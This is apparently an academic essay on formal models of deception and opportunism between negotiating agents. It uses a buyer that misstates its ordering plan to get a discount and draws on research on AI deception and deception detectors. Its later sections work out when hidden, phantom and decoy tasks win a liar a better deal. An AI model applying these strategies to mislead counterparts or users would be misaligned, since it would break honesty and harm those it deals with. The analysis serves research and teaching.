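The buyer may not need to say anything to mislead the supplier. Suppose the supplier assumes from experience that new customers order all year. Let q again mean that the two carry out a plan of exactly one order. The buyer withholds its plan if it intends q, does not communicate that intention, and intends the supplier not to believe that it has it. A buyer that never thought of mentioning its plan does not meet the last condition. The disclosure assumption would rule out withholding unless it allowed exceptions.

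Sakama and colleagues distinguish withholding information from concealing it, which means actively hiding it. They adopt the view that withholding is immoral if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide the information. Their logic cannot express expectations, promises or duties of this kind, so it can be used to classify the buyer's silence but not to determine whether the buyer should have spoken.

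Every lie also involves withholding. A buyer that lies about having the twelve-order plan withholds the fact that it does not have it. A buyer can also withhold without lying, since a silent buyer makes no statement and may be content to leave the supplier unsure.

The buyer in section one would most like a year of monthly deliveries but can afford only one delivery. If it states this preference truthfully, leaves out its budget and expects the supplier to infer a twelve-order plan, it may be telling a half-truth. Here s is the preference and r is Int(i, p). The buyer believes s, believes that r is false and intends the supplier to believe both. It has the same deceptive intention as the liar, although everything it says is true.

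Sakama and colleagues recommend that an agent use the first of these that would achieve its goal: a half-truth, withholding information, bullshit, or a lie. They also recommend telling no bigger lie than the goal requires. Their ranking reflects how far the speaker departs from sincere communication, not the harm to the hearer. If the supplier gives the discount and receives one order, it loses 10 whether the buyer lied or told a half-truth.

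### A change of mind

These definitions describe a speaker at a single moment, because Sakama and colleagues leave time out of their logic. Adding Panzarasa and Jennings's time stamps lets us follow the buyer's plan over time. Int(i, p, January) means that in January the buyer intends to place the twelve orders. Suppose five buyers each say in January that they have this intention, and each wants the supplier to believe it.

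| What happened to the plan | Int(i, p, January) | Int(i, p, March) | How the definitions classify the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer never had it | False | False | Lied in January |
| The buyer dropped it and told the supplier | True | False | Sincere both times |
| The buyer dropped it and deliberately hid this | True | False | Sincere in January, withheld information in March |
| The buyer dropped it but repeated its claim | True | False | Sincere in January, lied in March |
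| The buyer adopted it only after making the claim | False | True | Lied in January |

A later change of mind does not turn the January statement into a lie. The last buyer's statement is still a lie even if that buyer goes on to place all twelve orders and the supplier loses nothing.

A cunning buyer might try to stay honest by intending, in January, to place twelve orders while already expecting to give up the plan in March. Weak realism blocks this if the buyer also believes that giving up the plan would mean placing fewer than twelve orders. The buyer would then believe that it won't place twelve orders, so it could not intend to. Sakama and colleagues' axioms do not include weak realism.

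Introspection applies only to an agent's current intentions. In January, the buyer cannot be honestly wrong about what it plans to do, but it can be wrong about whether it will keep to that plan. In March, it can misremember what it intended in January. "I meant it when I said it" is about the past, so it can be a lie, an honest mistake or bullshit.

A language model asked about an earlier choice may never have made one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a model told to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Later, the user asks for the number. One can run the game repeatedly, making the model select its most likely words until the final answer, which it draws at random. Every run is in the same state before that answer, so if the runs give different numbers, the model cannot have chosen a different number in each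 run beforehand.

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. Asking a model in March whether it intended twelve orders in January can lead to this mistake. The question changes the text the model is working from, and the model may produce a plausible reason it never acted on. Even a consistent answer would not show whether the model dropped a plan or never had one. Shkolnikov considers measurements of a model's internal representations better evidence for claims about earlier choices.

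### Reading intentions off behaviour

A programmer can give an agent an explicit list of beliefs and intentions and inspect that list, but an agent that learned to bargain by trial and error may not have one. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) therefore define belief and intention by what an agent does and what it would do if circumstances changed.

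A structural causal game is a diagram of the variables in a situation, with rules for how they affect one another. Some variables represent chance events, some the agents' decisions, and some their payoffs. An analyst can intervene by fixing one variable and working out how the agents would respond. Ward and colleagues use this to define three notions:

- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known it was false.
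- An agent intends to influence a variable if that was its reason for the decision, so that it would have decided differently had the effect already been achieved.
- An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and S does not believe it.

Their main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only it knows which. It gains 2 if its opponent does not attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or for not attacking a strong one. In one equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gains 2 by defending, but would gain only 1 by retreating.

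Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent has a belief only if it makes a difference to the agent's behaviour. When the signaller is weak, the opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it holds back as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. The signaller defends to prevent an attack, since it would retreat if no attack were possible. It does not believe that it is strong, because it defends regardless of its strength. It therefore deceives its opponent. By the same test, however, a strong signaller does not believe that it is strong either, even though it has observed its own strength.

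The buyer fits this pattern if one treats its plan as a private variable with the values "twelve orders" and "one order". Suppose buyers always announce twelve orders, and enough of them mean it for the supplier to grant the discount. The supplier then acts as though it knew the plan was twelve orders, but it would charge 100 if it knew the plan was one. A buyer that plans one order and announces twelve to get the discount deceives the supplier.

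The method also suggests how to tell a liar from a buyer that later changes its mind. Researchers can change what the buyer knows in January so that it expects to order only once, then see what it announces. A sincere buyer would stop announcing twelve orders, while a liar would continue. Researchers can test for an empty threat just as easily by making the supplier refuse and seeing whether the buyer leaves. These tests work on a learned agent because researchers can change its inputs, which they could rarely do with a human negotiator.

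Unlike the logic of dishonesty, the causal definition includes payoffs. But it requires the supplier to form the false belief, so it does not count a failed lie as deception. It also treats belief as all or nothing, a limit that Ward and colleagues acknowledge. It has no operator for a belief about an intention, so the supplier can have a belief about the buyer's plan only if the analyst adds that plan to the diagram as a variable.

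Two of their other examples concern honest errors. In one, a submarine correctly reports the position of a minefield, but noise distorts the message and misleads the receiver. The sender did not intend this, so it has not deceived anyone. In the other, a tennis umpire misjudges a ball but makes the call he believes to be right, so he has not deceived anyone either.

### Is it legitimate to ascribe intentions to a learned agent?

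Many researchers object to saying that a machine-learning system believes or intends anything. Ward and colleagues reply that their definitions concern behaviour and so avoid the disputed claim that the system has a theory of mind. This reply is reasonable for predicting how the buyer will respond to a changed price, but it gives no reason to think that the buyer has an inner state resembling a human intention.

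Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) develop the account of intention further in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their basic definition, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to produce that outcome. This definition suits the buyer better than asking whether it would have acted differently. The announcement itself doesn't affect the buyer's payoff, so if the price were 80 whatever the buyer said, truth and falsehood would be equally good and it might announce either.

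They also give a purely behavioural test, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the test agrees with their definition based on the agent's own beliefs and payoffs if the agent always adapts optimally and departs from the alternative only for a strictly higher payoff. A buyer that kept announcing twelve orders out of habit, even with the discount guaranteed, would violate the second condition, so the test would miss its intention to get the discount.

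They applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of that agent, the agent still went on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once the coin was within reach, so it did intend to get the coin.

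The test gave a less clear result for GPT-4, a language model from 2023. It translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions at first, or that naming the explosive changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. A prompt meant to fix one outcome can also change other things. Telling a buyer model that its discount is guaranteed might make it generally more careful about honesty.

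Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that questions about current language models' beliefs and goals may have no definite answer. They also separate conditioned deception, a learned response to a cue, from tactical deception, where an agent acts because of the effect on another's mind. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has previously got it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit.

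The 2023 causal definition still seems to count the dog as a deceiver. The dog whines to get the door opened, whether or not it needs the toilet, and its owner falsely believes that it does. The definition requires the dog to intend to influence its owner's decision, but not its owner's belief. A buyer program that had merely learned that announcing twelve orders lowers the price would also qualify. A tester could check for tactical deception by showing the program that the supplier has already seen its purchase plan. If the program still announces twelve orders, its announcement probably does not depend on what the supplier believes.

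A survey, *AI Deception* (2025), leaves intention out of its definition of deception. A signal counts as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. But the receiver's belief must also conflict with the signaller's own, so researchers still have to decide what the signaller believes.

The causal account also concerns a different kind of intention from the one the buyer announces. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. Their definition can be used to show that the buyer made its announcement to get a discount, but not whether it planned to place twelve orders. They suggest, however, that an agent commits itself to future decisions when it chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. One could therefore look for the buyer's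 plan in its policy.

On that reading, some apparent changes of mind don't count as changes. Suppose the buyer expects prices to hold and sincerely says in January that it intends to place twelve orders, then stops in March because a rival supplier has become cheaper. In an account that uses time-stamped formulas, the buyer had the intention and dropped it. But if its January policy was to order until somebody offered a better price, it followed the same policy throughout, and "twelve orders" described that policy incompletely.

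## Which conditions make an agent able and willing to mislead?

An agent can mislead another about its plan if the other does not already know the plan, and has a reason to if their interests differ. Panzarasa and Jennings trace opportunism to four conditions. Three create the opportunity, and the fourth, diverging interests, supplies the motive.

- **Private information:** before an agreement, each agent knows relevant things that the others do not.
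- **Bounded rationality:** agents have limited ability to calculate, communicate and foresee.
- **Diverging interests:** what is best for one agent is rarely exactly what is best for the others.
- **Incomplete agreements:** no agreement can settle in advance what everybody should do in every circumstance.

All four are present in the example, provided that the supplier has no time to investigate every new customer.

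### How a belief about another agent's plan comes to be false

Property 3 of Panzarasa and Jennings's model is that an agent's belief about another's intention may be wrong. Formally, for agents jointly committed to a goal, Bel(j, Int(i, p)) does not imply Int(i, p), so j can believe that i intends p when i does not. The implication fails because belief in the model lacks axiom T, which would make everything an agent believes true. The four-world countermodel for Property 4 also works here. Property 4 concerns the further case in which the buyer wants the supplier to be wrong.

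Panzarasa and Jennings describe two ways an agent can hold a false belief about another's intention. The belief may be false from the start, as when a supplier takes a detailed first enquiry to mean that the buyer wants a year's supply. Or it may go out of date. For example, in January the buyer intends to place twelve orders and says so, in March it gives up the plan, and in April the supplier still believes the buyer intends to place them. The formula covers both cases without distinguishing them, because it compares the belief and the intention at a single time. To tell them apart, it would also have to specify whether the buyer had the intention when the supplier formed its belief.

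Neither case requires deceit. But an outdated belief lets even a buyer that was honest in January mislead simply by keeping quiet, though it did nothing to create that opportunity.

Panzarasa and Jennings present Property 3 as a consequence of bounded rationality, but the formula holds under much weaker assumptions. Even the perfect reasoners in their logic can be wrong about each other. If everything the supplier can observe is consistent with the buyer intending to place either one order or twelve, the supplier cannot work out which. Bounded rationality matters when the evidence exists. A supplier that has the buyer's published budget but no time to read it is as easy to mislead as one that has no access to the budget.

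### Adverse selection

Panzarasa and Jennings call any opportunism before an agreement "adverse selection", because it is adverse to the other party's interests. Economists usually use the term more narrowly, for cases where a seller cannot tell its customers apart and so its terms attract the ones that cost it most.

The supplier faces both problems. Suppose a second buyer wants one unit and would pay at most 90. It would not buy at the single-order price of 100, but the volume price of 80 gives it a reason to announce a year of orders. The volume price therefore brings in a new customer, on which the supplier loses 10.

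### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is opportunism after an agreement. An agent can exploit gaps in the terms, which remain partly because deciding in advance what to do in each case takes effort. Even where the terms are clear, the other side may be unable to tell whether the agent has kept them, or may have to spend resources to find out. Panzarasa and Jennings point out that moral hazard can arise even if nobody had private information before the agreement.

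For example, the buyer and the supplier might agree on monthly orders for as long as the buyer needs the component. The buyer intends to keep the agreement, but in April it finds a cheaper source and falsely reports that it no longer needs the component. The supplier cannot check the buyer's stock, so it cannot tell whether the report is true.

### Does Property 4 cover both?

Property 4 seems to describe adverse selection, since it concerns what an agent pretends before the group has settled on a plan. Panzarasa and Jennings argue that it also covers moral hazard, because the formula applies only to agents that are already jointly committed to a goal. That commitment is an incomplete agreement, so an agent that lies about its plan during the negotiation is exploiting a gap in an agreement it has already made.

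The argument works for the agreement to negotiate only if the lie is timed from that agreement instead of from the sale. The buyer lies after committing itself to seek a sale but before the sale takes place. The lie is therefore moral hazard relative to the commitment and adverse selection relative to the sale, and the formula does not distinguish the two.

For the sale itself, the argument mostly fails. If the two agents are jointly committed to the twelve-order plan, then by Property 1 the buyer intends to carry it out and cannot be merely pretending. If the buyer secretly gives up the plan in March, the definition of joint commitment implies that the agents were never jointly committed, so the buyer has not misbehaved after an agreement. This logic rules out a natural example of moral hazard, in which an agent agrees to a plan while faking its intention to carry it out.

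An agent can still pretend about anything the agreed plan leaves open. If the buyer and supplier have agreed on twelve orders at 80 but not on when the buyer pays, the buyer can claim that it plans to pay on delivery while planning to pay three months later. This fits Property 4 as well as Panzarasa and Jennings's description of agents exploiting loopholes. But a supplier that quietly switches to a cheaper metal does not fit the formula if it has no intention about what the buyer believes.

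### Opportunism as opposed values, unequal knowledge and intention

Panzarasa and Jennings explain what makes opportunism possible, but not when a particular agent will act on the opportunity. A series of papers by the computer scientist Jieting Luo takes up that question. It begins with a formal definition in Luo, Dignum and Meyer, in *A Formal Model of Opportunism Based on Situation Calculus*, which Luo (2018), in *A Formal Account of Opportunism in Multi-agent Systems*, later revised. An agent i behaves opportunistically towards an agent j if it performs an action that meets three conditions:

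- **Opposed values:** the action makes things better by i's values and worse by j's.
- **Knowledge asymmetry:** i knows this, j does not, and i knows that j does not.
- **Intention:** i performs the action in order to promote its own value.

Agent j does not know that the action sets the two agents' values against each other, even though j may know the facts about the goods. Luo and colleagues imagine a sale in which the buyer and seller both know that a cup is broken, but the sale is still opportunistic because the buyer does not realise that a broken cup is worth less than the seller is asking.

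This makes the definition broader than misrepresentation of intention. Suppose the supplier knows that the buyer wants only one unit, but has forgotten its own set-up cost and so thinks that a sale at 80 will earn it 10. A buyer that knows about this mistake and accepts the price behaves opportunistically, even though it has been open about its plan.

Luo also shows that an opportunistic agent knows it will harm the other agent but need not intend to. For example, a free rider who uses a public service without paying does not aim to reduce other people's share. If axiom K held for intention, the agent would count as intending any harm that necessarily follows from its intended action.

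Luo avoids the problem with neighbourhood semantics. For each situation, this method lists the sets of situations that the agent intends, instead of drawing arrows to possible worlds. A dental patient's list can include "my tooth gets fixed" but not "I am in pain", even if fixing the tooth always hurts. Likewise, the buyer can intend the discount and merely foresee the loss.

### When an agent can and wants to

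*A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Opportunistic Propensity in Multi-agent Systems* (Luo, Meyer and Knobbout, 2020) starts from the principle that an agent will behave opportunistically when it has both the ability and the desire to do so. Its model is a transition system, a set of states in which each available action leads from one state to exactly one next state. The model also specifies which states each agent cannot tell apart.

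Values are formulas that are true or false in a state, such as "the buyer has the component". An agent's value system ranks its values from least to most important, without ties. An action promotes a value by changing it from false to true, and demotes a value by changing it from true to false. When comparing two states, an agent considers only its most important value that is true in one state and false in the other.

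Let v be the most important of i's values that an action a changes, and w the most important of j's values that a changes. The action is opportunistic if i knows that a promotes v and demotes w, j does not know this, and i knows that j does not know it. This version has no separate operator for intention, because Luo assumes that rational agents always intend to promote their own values.

Wanting to act is a matter of dominance. One action dominates another if every result the agent considers possible from the first is better than every result it considers possible from the second. An agent discards the actions that others dominate, and those that remain are its rational alternatives. The main theorem of Luo and colleagues is that an agent is likely to perform an opportunistic action if and only if three conditions hold:

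1. The agent knows that the action will promote its own value and demote the other's, and the other does not know this.
2. The agent prefers the resulting state to the present one, and the other has the opposite preference.
3. No other action the agent knows to be available dominates this one.

The second condition is redundant because it follows from the first. Whatever an agent knows is true, so the action does have opposite effects on the two agents' values. The list also omits a requirement of the definition, that the agent knows the other is ignorant. A buyer that suspects the supplier has already seen its budget could meet all three conditions without meeting the definition. Adding this requirement to the first condition makes the theorem hold.

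### The buyer and supplier as a transition system

The example needs only two starting states. In s1, the real one, the buyer plans a single order, and in s2 it plans twelve. Only the buyer knows which state it is in. The model represents one action at a time, so "claiming the volume price" has to stand for the whole deal, in which the buyer announces a year of orders, pays 80 per unit and then orders as many units as it really planned.

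Let the buyer have two values. The more important is having the component for less than 100, and the other is having the component at all. The supplier's only value is not having lost money on this buyer. From s1, the buyer's actions have these results:

| Buyer's action in s1 | Has the component for less than 100 | Has the component | Supplier has not lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim the volume price | True | True | False |
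| Pay 100 | False | True | True |
| Do nothing | False | False | True |

Claiming the volume price in s1 is opportunistic. The claim promotes the buyer's most important value and demotes the supplier's, and the buyer knows it will hurt the supplier because the buyer knows they are in s1. The supplier does not know the claim will hurt it, because it considers s2 possible, and in s2 the same claim would leave it 100 better off. The buyer is aware that the supplier does not know.

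Making the claim is also the buyer's only rational alternative, since it dominates both paying 100 and doing nothing. Luo and colleagues caution that "likely" does not mean certain, because an agent with several rational alternatives may choose another one. This buyer has no other, so the model predicts that it will make the claim.

Suppose the buyer also values misleading nobody, and ranks this above its other values. Claiming the volume price in s1 would demote this value, so the buyer would rather do nothing than make the claim. It prefers paying 100 to both, because that gets it the component without misleading anybody. A buyer that ranks this value below the discount makes the claim, as before. Both buyers have the same opportunity to mislead, and they act differently only because they rank their values differently.

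Another of Luo's propositions is that opportunism is impossible between two agents with the same value system. The most important value changed by an action would be the same for both, and no action can promote and demote the same value at once. Agents with similar motives can still have different value systems. A buyer and a supplier that each want money for themselves do, because "the buyer has money" and "the supplier has money" are different formulas. Two purchasing programs that both rank the same company's profit highest could share a value system.

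The agents' values must also conflict over the action in question, not just differ. Luo notes that someone who wants the broken cup only as decoration loses nothing by buying it. A supplier that cares more about winning a new customer than about losing 10 would likewise be content with the single order.

The other proposition is that the buyer must have ruled out some state that the supplier considers possible (s2 in the example). The buyer could not exploit a supplier that knew everything the buyer knows.

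### Which conditions are necessary

A successful lie about a plan and an opportunistic action in Luo's sense have different requirements.

| Condition | For a successful lie about a plan | For opportunism in Luo's sense |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier does not know the plan | Necessary | Not necessary if it overlooks the harm for another reason |
| The two agents' values conflict | Not necessary, since an agent can lie out of kindness | Necessary |
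| The buyer knows that the supplier will lose | Not necessary | Necessary |
| The supplier reasons imperfectly | Not necessary, but makes success likelier | Not necessary, but makes ignorance likelier |
| The agreement has gaps | Not necessary, but makes the lie more tempting | Not necessary, but makes a gain likelier |
| No other action is better for the buyer | Not necessary, since a lie can be unwise | Necessary only for a rational agent to choose it |

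An agent can mislead even by signing a binding contract, as Lear reportedly did with Ford. A buyer with a contract for twelve orders could still lie about its plan, but lying would be less attractive if the supplier could enforce the contract.

### What the models leave out

The transition system uses a logic of knowledge, which can represent ignorance but not false belief. The supplier can be unsure whether the buyer plans one order or twelve, but it cannot be convinced of twelve when the buyer plans only one. Luo also assumes that agents learn nothing from an action beyond the effects they already expected, so the buyer's announcement cannot change the supplier's mind. The model therefore describes how an agent exploits another's ignorance, whereas Panzarasa and Jennings describe an agent that tries to create a false belief. Even a buyer that said nothing and accepted a discount the supplier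 offered to every newcomer could satisfy Luo's definition.

When the deal is a sequence of actions rather than one, the supplier has lost 10 after the first delivery even with an honest buyer, whose second order makes up the loss. Luo's separate definition for such sequences can distinguish this buyer from an opportunist. The sequence as a whole must leave the other agent worse off, and none of the opportunist's later actions may undo the harm once it has occurred. The individual actions need not be opportunistic. In a large population, for example, nobody may notice each small payment that a free rider avoids, but the missed payments together do harm.

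The propensity model also leaves out norms, reputation, warranties and contracts, which Luo and colleagues list as future work. Luo does define opportunism towards a whole system with rules, which takes the place of the supplier. An agent is opportunistic towards the system when it demotes the system's value by breaking a prohibition without the system's knowledge. If a market's rules allowed buyers to overstate their plans, the buyer's claim would be opportunistic towards the supplier but not towards the market.

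The model handles uncertainty about being caught especially badly. Suppose the buyer thinks the supplier might check its budget and refuse to sell. The buyer then no longer knows that claiming the volume price will benefit it, so the claim doesn't count as opportunism, however small the buyer thinks the risk is. The model also can't predict what the buyer will do. The claim may lead to a better or worse result than paying 100, so neither action dominates the other and the model counts both as rational. A real buyer would weigh the chance of being caught against the gain, but the model can't represent this because it has no probabilities.

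The model also doesn't represent amounts. "The buyer has the component for less than 100" is true whether the buyer saves 1 or 20, so a buyer that ranks this goal above honesty would lie as readily to save 1 as to save 20. Luo considers adding up weighted values instead, but uses only the most important one because opportunistic agents are supposed to ignore other agents' interests altogether, not just give them less weight.

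Harm, too, means being worse off than before the deal, not than under an honest deal. If the supplier had no set-up cost, a single order at 80 would still earn it 10 and its one value would remain true, even though the false plan would cost it 20 compared with a sale at 100. The claim would count as opportunism only if the supplier also had a value such as "nobody has bought a single unit below the full price".

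## When does declaring a false goal or plan win a better deal?

A false declaration wins a better deal when the negotiation's rules use it to divide the work or the gains, and the liar still achieves its real goal. Luo's model cannot measure how much an agent gains by lying, because it has no amounts. The computer scientists Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein put numbers on costs and gains, so they could compare the results of lying and telling the truth. In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) considered agents that hide some of their tasks. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) turned this into a general theory of which lies benefit the liar.

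In their framework, both agents begin a negotiation by declaring, at the same time, what they want done. The protocol, or set of rules for reaching agreement, treats these declarations as true and turns them into a joint plan. An agent's utility is what it saves compared with doing its own work alone, and no agent accepts a plan that gives it negative utility. Among the acceptable plans, the protocol selects one that maximises the product of the two utilities, which is the solution the mathematician John Nash derived from a list of fairness conditions.

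### Declared goals and declared intentions

A declared goal describes what an agent wants done, by anyone, while a declared intention describes what the agent has committed itself to bringing about. The supplier grants its discount because of what it expects the buyer to do later. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents do not need to predict each other's conduct, because an outside authority can enforce the agreed plan. Under such rules, a buyer that declared twelve orders would have to take twelve units and pay 960, even though it wanted only one.

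A false goal also works without the false belief that Property 4 describes, because the protocol uses the declared goal in its calculations whether or not anyone believes it.

The results are still relevant to misstated plans. The protocol measures each agent's gain against the cost of pursuing its goal alone, so an agent that misstates its goal also misstates what it would do without an agreement. Some of the lies also include a false plan, as when an agent accepts a delivery route that it will not travel.

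### Two agents with letters to deliver

A task-oriented domain consists of a set of tasks, a list of agents and a cost function c, which gives the cost for a single agent to carry out any set of tasks. Doing no tasks has zero cost, and adding tasks never lowers the cost. The agents cannot interfere with each other, so each could always do its own work alone. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's main example, agents deliver letters along a network of roads and return to the post office. The cost is the distance an agent travels, regardless of how many letters it carries.

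An agent can lie about its tasks in three ways:

- **Hidden task:** the agent has a letter that it does not declare.
- **Phantom task:** the agent declares a letter that does not exist and that it could not produce.
- **Decoy task:** the agent declares a letter that does not exist but that it could write if somebody asked for it.

The protocol may allow pure, mixed or all-or-nothing deals. A pure deal divides the tasks between the agents. A mixed deal divides the tasks into two bundles and assigns them by a lottery with agreed odds. An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one bundle contains every task.

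Suppose two agents each have letters for a farm and a school, on separate roads from the post office. The farm is 2 miles away and the school is 1 mile away, so either agent working alone would travel 6 miles to deliver its letters and return. If both tell the truth under pure deals, one agent goes to the farm and saves 2 miles, while the other goes to the school and saves 4. A coin toss decides which goes where, so each expects to save 3 miles.

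If agent 1 hides its letter for the school, it seems to need only the 4-mile round trip to the farm, so going to the farm appears to save it nothing. The protocol therefore sends it to the school with agent 2's letter, and it delivers its hidden letter there too. It travels 2 miles instead of 6.

Agent 1 could also invent a letter for a cottage 3 miles beyond the school. Agent 2 would not agree to go there, because the trip would take 8 miles and its own letters take only 6. The protocol has to assign the school and the cottage to agent 1, which turns back at the school and again travels 2 miles.

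| Agent 1 declares letters for | What it saves under a pure deal | Its chance of having to do everything under an all-or-nothing deal | What it saves under an all-or-nothing deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farm and the school (the truth) | 3 | 1/2 | 3 |
| The farm only | 4 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| The farm, the school and the cottage | 4 | 3/4 | 1.5 |

Hiding the school letter or inventing the cottage letter gains agent 1 a mile at agent 2's expense under pure deals, but leaves agent 1 worse off under all-or-nothing deals. If agent 1 hides the school letter, it still has to deliver that letter when agent 2 is chosen to deliver everything else. If it invents the cottage letter, it appears to have more work of its own, so it has to accept a higher chance of doing the whole round. If agent 2 gets the round instead, agent 1 has to hand over a letter that does not exist. The pure-deal results combine two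 of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, and the all-or-nothing results apply their theorem that such deals split the apparent saving equally.

The cottage letter is the closest parallel to the buyer's twelve orders. Agent 1 gets the better route by agreeing to a trip it does not plan to make. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that somebody can enforce agreed plans, yet they call this lie safe because agent 2 cannot check whether agent 1 delivered the letter. Nobody can enforce the plan without evidence that agent 1 broke it. In the buyer's case, the supplier can easily count the missing orders, but no agreement obliges the buyer to place them.

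### How the cost of combining tasks affects lying

Whether a lie can win a better deal also depends on how costs change when an agent combines tasks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define three classes of cost function, where X, Y and Z are any finite sets of tasks.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y) | Letters on any road network |
| Concave | If Y contains X, then c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X) | Letters on roads without loops; database queries |
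| Modular | c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y) | Faxes, where each number costs a fixed amount to dial |

In a subadditive domain, doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. Delivering letters would not meet this condition if agents could stop at their last address, because an agent with letters in opposite directions would have to come back past the post office. In a concave domain, adding tasks to a list never adds more work than adding the same tasks to a shorter list contained in it. In a modular domain, combining two lists saves only the work of the tasks they share. Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive.

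The next table shows which lies can help an agent get a better deal in each class of domain. A lie counts if it helps in at least one situation in some domain of that class.

| Cost function | Deals allowed | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays with a penalty | Can pay |
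| Subadditive | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays with a penalty | Can pay |
| Concave | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Concave | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Pure | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |

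"With a penalty" means that an agent is fined if its lie is discovered. This can happen when the lottery gives the phantom task to the other agent, which then asks for a letter that doesn't exist. If the fine is large enough, the lie is not worth the risk. A decoy avoids this risk because the liar can produce the letter.

Decoys can pay under all-or-nothing deals because of how the protocol sets the odds. Let C1 and C2 be the costs at which agents 1 and 2 could do their own declared tasks alone, and let C be the cost of doing all the declared tasks. Splitting the saving equally gives agent 1 the following chance of having to do everything:

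1/2 + (C1 − C2) / 2C

Suppose agent 1 adds a decoy that raises C1 by x and C by y. If agent 1 has to do everything, it can skip the decoy, so its real cost is still C. The lie therefore helps only if it lowers agent 1's chance of doing everything, which happens when xC is less than y(C1 − C2). In a concave domain, y is never more than x and C1 − C2 is never more than C, so this condition cannot be met and the decoy cannot help.

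On roads with loops, an invented address can be on agent 1's own route but far from the best route for the combined round. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, agent 1 would travel 6 alone, agent 2 would travel 4, and the combined round takes 7. If both are honest, each saves 1.5. Agent 1 then invents an address that leaves its own route at 6 but lengthens the combined round to 9, so x is 0 and y is 2. Its chance of doing everything falls from 9/14 to 11/18, and it really saves 1.72, about 0.22 more than if it were honest. Agent 2 saves only 0.5, which is 1 less, because it has to make the longer round whenever the lottery gives it the job.

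Agent 1 can try this without knowing which letters agent 2 has. If it knows only that its own letters require a longer trip than agent 2's, it can invent letters to addresses it would pass anyway. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that such a lie may help agent 1 and will never hurt it.

An agent can gain by hiding a task under mixed deals, even in modular domains. In another of their examples, six addresses each lie 1 from the post office on separate roads, and each agent has letters for five of them. Each agent would travel 10 alone. If both are honest, each saves 4. If agent 1 hides a letter for an address where agent 2 also has one, the protocol may choose a deal that usually sends agent 1 only to that address and one other. In that case, agent 1 delivers its hidden letter without extra travel, which brings its expected saving to 4.5. An all-or-nothing deal includes no such short route past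 the hidden address, so the same lie would save agent 1 less than 4.

### A false goal in the blocks world

In a state-oriented domain, a goal is a set of acceptable final states instead of a list of tasks. Actions have side effects, so one agent can achieve or obstruct another's goal by accident. *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1991) showed that agents that rearrange blocks can benefit from lying, and examined how conflict between their goals affects this. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* gives worked examples, both for goals that can all be achieved together and for goals that cannot.

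In these examples, blocks stand in numbered slots, and picking up or putting down a block costs 1. An agent's utility is the worth of its goal minus the cost of its work. That worth is the highest cost the agent would accept to achieve the goal, which here equals the cost of achieving it alone.

An agent can profit more easily from hiding part of its goal when another agent's work may achieve that part as a side effect, which never happens with a hidden letter. Suppose agent 1 wants a black block on a grey one in slot 2, and agent 2 wants a white block on a grey one in slot 1. Each would need 8 operations alone, but together they can achieve both goals in 8, so each saves 4. If agent 1 claims that it would accept the black block on any block in slot 2, it appears to need only 2 operations alone. It then has to do only 2 of the 8 operations, while agent 2 does the other 6. The only state that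 satisfies both agent 2's goal and agent 1's false one also satisfies agent 1's real goal, so agent 1 saves 6.

This lie depends on one final state satisfying both agents. In a second example, no final state satisfies both. Agent 1 wants to reverse the two blocks in slot 2 and leave slot 1 alone, while agent 2 wants to reverse the two blocks in slot 1 and leave slot 2 alone. The agents share no subgoal, but each can still benefit from the other's help. An agent working alone needs 8 operations to reverse a stack, whereas two agents working together need only 2 operations each, because each can lift one block and they can put the blocks back in reverse order.

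They can therefore agree to a multi-plan deal, in which a lottery decides whose goal they will achieve and both then work on it. If q is the chance that they achieve agent 1's goal, their real utilities are:

- Agent 1: q(8 − 2) − (1 − q)2 = 8q − 2
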